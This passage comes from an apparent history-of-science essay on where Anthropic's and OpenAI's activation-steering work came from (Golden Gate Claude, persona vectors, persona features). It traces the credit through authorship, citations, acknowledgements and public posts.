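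Arditi is the most direct personal link between the earlier methods and a laboratory's steering work. His case is better evidence than MacDiarmid's move because he did the same task in both projects. He computed a difference of means for refusal in 2024 and helped to compute differences of means for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in 2025. This does not show that he alone chose the method, or that it came from CAA in particular. The subtraction was widely known by 2025, so Lindsey or Chen could have proposed it just as easily, and Arditi's refusal work compared two kinds of request, whereas CAA compares two answers.

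Lindsey is a link between *Persona vectors* and Golden Gate Claude. He led the steering experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet and is the last author of *Persona vectors*, a position that usually goes to a project's senior researcher. But the paper's main method does not use SAE features, even though Arditi and Chen trained SAEs on the same two open models that year. The interest in controlling a model's character therefore seems to owe more to Lindsey than the method does.

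Evans, of the Berkeley research group Truthful AI, is an author of both *Persona vectors* and the 2025 paper in which Jan Betley and others reported emergent misalignment. He therefore helped discover the problem that OpenAI set out to explain and helped develop one of the rival tools for controlling it. OpenAI's paper and Anthropic's announcement of persona vectors came two months apart, and researchers at both companies were working on the same behaviour. Evans's involvement explains why so much of the persona vectors work concerns fine-tuning on bad data, but it doesn't explain the subtraction. Betley's team did not need subtraction, because they studied what models wrote and did not steer their activations.

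### OpenAI's authors

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* lists all its authors under OpenAI, and none of them co-wrote ActAdd, CAA or RepE. On authorship alone, OpenAI's project looks the most independent of the three.

The sources of OpenAI's project are the easiest to trace, because its paper names them. Work by Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic inspired OpenAI's model diffing, and Bricken also worked on the features behind Golden Gate Claude as an author of *Scaling Monosemanticity*. No one changed employer and the two companies' papers share no author, so the author lists don't show this influence, as they don't show any idea that a team takes from published papers.

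Even when a paper lists only company affiliations, some of its authors may have learned the subject elsewhere. Alex Makelov, an author on OpenAI's paper, had published results on steering with SAE features in 2024, in the name-completion study that Wu and colleagues cite. Like MacDiarmid on Anthropic's paper, he had earlier published work on steering, and there is no record of what part either played in choosing the method.

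### A debt to outsiders, or a boundary that was never clear

One can read these connections as evidence that Anthropic's steering work draws on outside research. Outsiders developed activation steering in 2023, largely with support from MATS, and Anthropic then hired or funded several of them. MacDiarmid, Panickssery and Cunningham became staff, and Arditi became a fellow. On this reading, Anthropic gained the expertise by bringing in these people, then applied it in its 2024 and 2025 papers. The order of events fits, at least for ActAdd, whose first title page lists nobody as affiliated with Anthropic.

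The other reading is that "inside" and "outside" were never two separate groups. The same person sometimes contributed to both the outside research and the company work that drew on it. Anthropic researchers contributed a hypothesis and an idea for an experiment to ActAdd, and questions and co-authors to CAA. The fellows who led *Persona vectors* were nominally independent of Anthropic but relied on it for funding. Most of these people knew one another through MATS and a small circle of research groups, and they often discussed unfinished work in public posts.

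The second reading fits CAA well. If Anthropic's later work resembles CAA, some of the credit belongs to people Anthropic employed by the time the revised paper appeared, and to a dataset the company made. It would therefore be misleading to say that Anthropic took persona vectors from strangers. But CAA was not Anthropic's own invention, since half its authors were elsewhere and it grew out of a MATS project under a mentor who has never worked for the company.

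Whether CAA counts as outside work affects how much credit Anthropic can claim for persona vectors, but every step the two methods share was already available from outside the company. Papers that did not come from Anthropic had described both the subtraction and the addition before CAA, and the only ActAdd author known to have joined Anthropic did so after the method was public.

For Golden Gate Claude, personal links are weaker evidence than the methods of how far the work rests on outside research. MacDiarmid, an ActAdd author, was on the team, and an Anthropic researcher had discussed steering with the ActAdd group a year earlier, so the team could easily have borrowed from that work. But the contribution statement gives MacDiarmid a small role, and Lindsey, who led the steering, has no known part in any of the 2023 methods. The authorship is consistent with a team that knew the outside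 work well but built its procedure from its own SAEs.

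## What the citations show and what they leave open

Author lists show that people moved between groups, but not whether anyone read a paper and used it. Citations record some of that reading, but an author may cite earlier work for an idea, a procedure, a comparison or just background. OpenAI credits outside steering research for its steering procedure. Anthropic's Golden Gate team cites such research as work that its experiments extend, but cites nobody where it explains how to clamp a feature.

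### Anthropic's paper of October 2023

Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity* about five months after the first ActAdd post and about four months after the paper on inference-time intervention. Their related-work section covers superposition, dictionary learning and disentanglement (training a network so that each internal dimension tracks one factor), but has no passage on steering. They list changing a network's behaviour predictably among the benefits of a good set of features, but mention no earlier attempts to do so there.

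"Towards Monosemanticity" credits outside researchers generously elsewhere. It acknowledges that Lee Sharkey's group focused on SAEs early, and it describes how other outside researchers partially replicated that work and extended it to larger models. It notes that its features for German text and title case resemble ones Logan Smith had found, and that its French feature resembles one reported by Wes Gurnee and others. It also includes a summary of a replication by Neel Nanda, an outside researcher.

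Because the researchers took this much care over credit, they probably did not think of pinning a feature as steering. They saw it as a way to check what a feature meant, so they discussed it alongside other work on features. They did not mention ActAdd, but that does not mean they had never heard of it. Tristan Hume, a co-author who led an early version of the paper's project, had suggested an experiment to the ActAdd group by May 2023.

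The paper also discusses a 2022 study led by Kenneth Li, first author of the inference-time intervention paper. Li and colleagues studied a model trained on the board game Othello and seemed to find that it did not represent the board as directions. Nanda then found that it did, if each piece was labelled by whether it belonged to the player about to move instead of by its colour. Bricken and colleagues thought this removed an apparent counterexample to the idea that features are directions.

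Templeton and colleagues later drew a different lesson from the same exchange, which was that the researchers had started with the wrong labels and that dictionary learning would not have needed any. Anthropic's main argument for SAEs over supervised steering vectors therefore relies on an example from outside researchers. The citation credits them with an idea, but that idea is about how to find directions and has little to do with how to steer along them.

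### Where *Scaling Monosemanticity* mentions steering

By May 2024 the team treated steering as an established subject. Templeton and colleagues write in their summary of key results that steering with features "extends prior work on steering models using other methods". When they introduce clamping, they first say that it "builds on a long history of modifying feature activations to test causal theories" and then mention other approaches to steering. This order fits their stated purpose of testing whether features do what their labels imply.

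Anthropic's researchers found a feature that is active on the names of functions that add numbers, and it reminded them of an outside result, the "function vectors" that Eric Todd and others had described in 2023. To test whether the feature stood for addition, they gave Claude a short program that multiplies 1 by 2 and clamped the feature to five times its maximum. Claude answered 3 and explained that the program returns a sum. The researchers credit Todd's group with a way of understanding the feature, but they intervened with the same method they used everywhere else.

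Templeton and colleagues give their main credits in a short related-work passage on activation steering. They define the term and cite four examples: inference-time intervention, ActAdd, CAA, and a study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark of how models represent true and false statements. They trace the ideas to vector arithmetic in image generators, citing papers from 2015, 2017 and 2019. They also cite a 2023 method by Nora Belrose and others for removing a concept. Last, they cite RepE as an agenda that had recently explored "related ideas".

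All of these are background credits. In this passage, Anthropic's team places ActAdd and CAA in the same family as feature steering but does not identify either as the source of its procedure. The team then explains how its work differs and admits that it has not rigorously tested features against other steering methods.

The same passage is evidence that Anthropic was not the first to steer with learned features. Templeton and colleagues say that the change to the activations can come from features found by dictionary learning, and cite three works for this. Alex Tamkin, who is also an author of both Anthropic papers on features, published *Codebook Features* with others in October 2023. Samuel Marks and others posted *Sparse Feature Circuits* in March 2024. The third work is *Activation Steering with SAEs*, a 2024 post by Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda in a progress update from Google DeepMind's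 interpretability team.

### What the reference list leaves out

The list omits the papers that most directly anticipated the Golden Gate experiment. One is the 2022 paper by Subramani, Suresh and Peters, which used the name "steering vectors" for language models. Another is the 2017 paper on OpenAI's sentiment neuron, one of the clearest examples in the "long history" of changing feature values to test causal theories. The list does include that paper's first author, Alec Radford, but for his work on image generators.

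These gaps probably reflect how researchers write related-work sections more than what the team knew. Templeton and colleagues warn that the literature would need its own review paper. Omitting the sentiment neuron also went against Anthropic's interest, since that precedent would have supported the case that its steering work was independent of ActAdd.

The web version of May 2024 and a PDF edition from May 2026 have the same passage on activation steering, but the PDF's reference list includes a paper that first appeared in June 2024. So somebody revised the list after publication, and may have changed a steering citation too. All the dated preprints cited in the steering passage are older than the original paper, so those citations could easily have been there from the start.

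### The method section cites nobody

Templeton and colleagues explain clamping step by step in the appendix without citing a source for any step. They also cite no source where they describe the comparison vectors for their test on seven concepts, although they use the same method as CAA, subtracting one average from another and adding a multiple of the result.

The appendix does cite outside work elsewhere. In the next part, on estimating how much each feature affects the output, the team cites the paper whose findings its result confirms and recommends a refinement by researchers at Google DeepMind. So the team had no rule against citations in technical sections. It may have thought the steering steps were too simple to need a citation, or that the related-work section had already given enough credit. The second explanation is persuasive for the rival vectors, because the main text refers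 readers to the related-work section for that comparison.

The contribution statement suggests another reason for caution, since Chris Olah wrote the related-work section while Jack Lindsey created the steering interface and led the steering experiments. The credits to ActAdd, CAA and RepE therefore show what Olah knew when he wrote the passage in 2024, not what Lindsey had read when he built the software. Lindsey did help write the appendix, the one place where a borrowed procedure would naturally be credited. It names no source for clamping, which is mild evidence that the team regarded clamping as its own.

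### OpenAI's credit at the steering step

OpenAI's paper cites earlier work for its steering step, where Anthropic's cites none. Wang and colleagues cite ActAdd and *Towards Monosemanticity* in the sentence that says they steer by adding a multiple of a latent's decoder vector to the activations at every token. ActAdd had added a multiple of a vector to a language model's residual stream, and *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken and colleagues, had used SAE features to change what a model writes.

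Neither work contains the whole step, since ActAdd adds its vectors only at the start of the prompt and Bricken and colleagues used a one-layer model. Golden Gate Claude is closest in substance, because it steered a deep chat model along a decoder vector at every token. Wang and colleagues cite that work too, but in their related-work section, as background on SAEs and on steering with SAE latents. They may have preferred to cite ActAdd for this step because Anthropic clamped its features and OpenAI did not.

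The related-work section largely clarifies what the citation means. Wang and colleagues say they use methods from earlier research on steering vectors, which "guided our approach for converting SAE latents into causal interventions on model internals". OpenAI's paper therefore credits outside work for the step where its method matches ActAdd and CAA. *Scaling Monosemanticity* contains no comparable statement about the steering step.

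The paragraph then credits ActAdd and CAA with computing steering vectors efficiently from a small number of labelled examples. That description fits ActAdd better than CAA, which used hundreds of pairs for each behaviour. The paragraph also credits Zou and colleagues with computing vectors from examples that lack individual labels but differ in how strongly they show a concept. OpenAI instead took its directions from an SAE, so it relies on the earlier idea of adding a direction to the activations and cites the methods of finding one as background.

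| Earlier work | Role in Templeton and colleagues | Role in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | Example of activation steering | Source for the steering step; vectors from labelled examples |
| CAA | Example of activation steering | Vectors from labelled examples |
| RepE | Recent agenda with related ideas | Vectors from examples without individual labels |
| Sentiment neuron | Not cited | Example of control along a single direction |
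| *Towards Monosemanticity* | The team's own method, now scaled up | Source for the steering step and for SAEs |

Wang and colleagues cite the sentiment neuron alongside later work on sentiment and on refusal, as evidence consistent with their finding that one direction in a middle layer can control a general property. They do not mention that it came from OpenAI, although it was the citation they could most easily have used to play down outside influence and claim steering as OpenAI's own invention.

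They also describe the performance of SAE steering against other vectors as mixed. They say that hybrid methods that target mixtures of latents seem to work best, and cite 2025 research suggesting that a better choice of latents may close the gap. They say that SAEs let them progress faster than "simpler representation engineering approaches", but they cite no particular method, so a reader cannot tell whether they tried the procedure of Zou and colleagues or something closer to CAA.

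Outside steering research also influenced what Wang and colleagues expected to find. Before describing the SAE, they argue that a few directions might explain a broad change in behaviour, and cite studies of toxicity, refusal (Andy Arditi and others, 2024) and emergent misalignment in support. They also cite Josh Engels and others, who found a case in which a steering vector at a single layer reproduced most of the effect of fine-tuning. That result makes Wang and colleagues' approach more plausible, because steering could not have mimicked emergent misalignment if the change had been spread too widely through the model.

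OpenAI's researchers describe the work of Anna Soligo's group, which got similar effects from a difference of means, as concurrent and as corroborating their own. This description doesn't imply that OpenAI was first or that it followed the other group.

### Thanks between the laboratories

Acknowledgements are a looser kind of credit, but they show more contact between the companies than the author lists do. Wang and colleagues thank Trenton Bricken, Jack Lindsey, Evan Hubinger and Owain Evans, among others, for feedback. Bricken had proposed the model comparison that inspired OpenAI's. Lindsey had led the steering of Claude 3 Sonnet, and Hubinger co-wrote the CAA paper. Evans co-wrote both the study that discovered emergent misalignment and *Persona vectors*.

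Contact also went in the other direction. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues thanked Daniel Mossing, later the last author on OpenAI's paper, along with Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Smith and other outside SAE researchers. The following year Templeton and colleagues thanked Hubinger and others for help with a dataset of unsafe code.

None of these notes mentions steering, and a name alone proves little. For example, Hubinger co-authored CAA, but his contribution to the Golden Gate paper was programs with security flaws, which the team needed to find its feature for unsafe code. Colleagues also tend to comment on a draft when the experiments are largely over. The thanks in OpenAI's paper are therefore poor evidence that Lindsey or Hubinger influenced the choice of method, though they make it very unlikely that either company was unaware of the other's steering work.

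### Papers and public posts

Most people learned of feature steering through Golden Gate Claude, and the post that introduced it mentions no outside work. Anthropic writes there that "we" found the features and can turn their strength up or down, and presents the demonstration as a sign of what its interpretability work can do. A reader could easily conclude that Anthropic had invented the idea of changing a model's activations. To learn otherwise, they would have had to follow the link to the paper and read as far as the related work, which comes after the results, discussion and limitations.

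The post also names none of Anthropic's own researchers or earlier papers, not even *Towards Monosemanticity*, and links only to the new research. The lack of outside citations therefore looks like the ordinary style of a product demonstration and gives no reason to suspect that Anthropic was hiding its reliance on outside research. Either way, outside researchers get little public credit, because few people who talked to the bridge-obsessed chatbot will have opened the long technical paper about it.

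The other two announcements give a little more credit to earlier research. Anthropic's post on persona vectors refers to "prior research in the field" without naming any of it. OpenAI's announcement credits Jan Betley and others with discovering the problem of emergent misalignment but leaves open where the steering came from. Press coverage can obscure the role of outside research further, as when The Decoder linked persona vectors to Anthropic's own bridge feature.

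Readers who relied on the public posts would therefore overestimate how much the companies invented. The papers correct this to different degrees. OpenAI's related-work section establishes where the steering step came from, while the one for Golden Gate Claude shows that the team knew the outside methods but not whether it used them.

### Who came first among the outsiders

The outside groups also disagree about who invented the technique. Turner and colleagues call the 2022 work on steering vectors pioneering, while MATS credits Turner's own groups with introducing them. A laboratory that wanted to acknowledge steering research had several candidates to credit, and its choice reflects convention as much as influence.

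Whether work appears as a paper or a blog post also affects who seems to come first. Templeton and colleagues list their examples of activation steering in what looks like date order, with inference-time intervention (June 2023) ahead of the ActAdd paper (August 2023). But the ActAdd group had published its first results in a blog post in May, and citing that post would have reversed the order.

Citation years mislead in a similar way. Wang and colleagues cite ActAdd and CAA under 2024 and RepE under 2025. All three had been public since 2023, but researchers often cite the latest version of a paper. A reader who relied on those dates would place RepE in the same year as OpenAI's own paper and might conclude that the two developed side by side.

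### What would fill the gaps

It remains unclear whether Lindsey or a colleague designed the clamping software for Golden Gate Claude with a published steering method in mind. The team could answer this with records that companies rarely publish, such as the first version of the steering code, notes from the meeting where they chose clamping over addition, or early drafts of the paper. A note citing ActAdd would be strong evidence of borrowing. A note that referred only to the 2023 pinning experiments would support the view that the team developed clamping independently, although the researchers who ran those experiments could also have known about ActAdd.

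Testimony could also help, but researchers seldom remember exactly where a simple idea came from, and adding a vector to a model's activations is a very simple idea. Even honest accounts from the whole team might not separate what they worked out themselves from what they absorbed from widely read papers.
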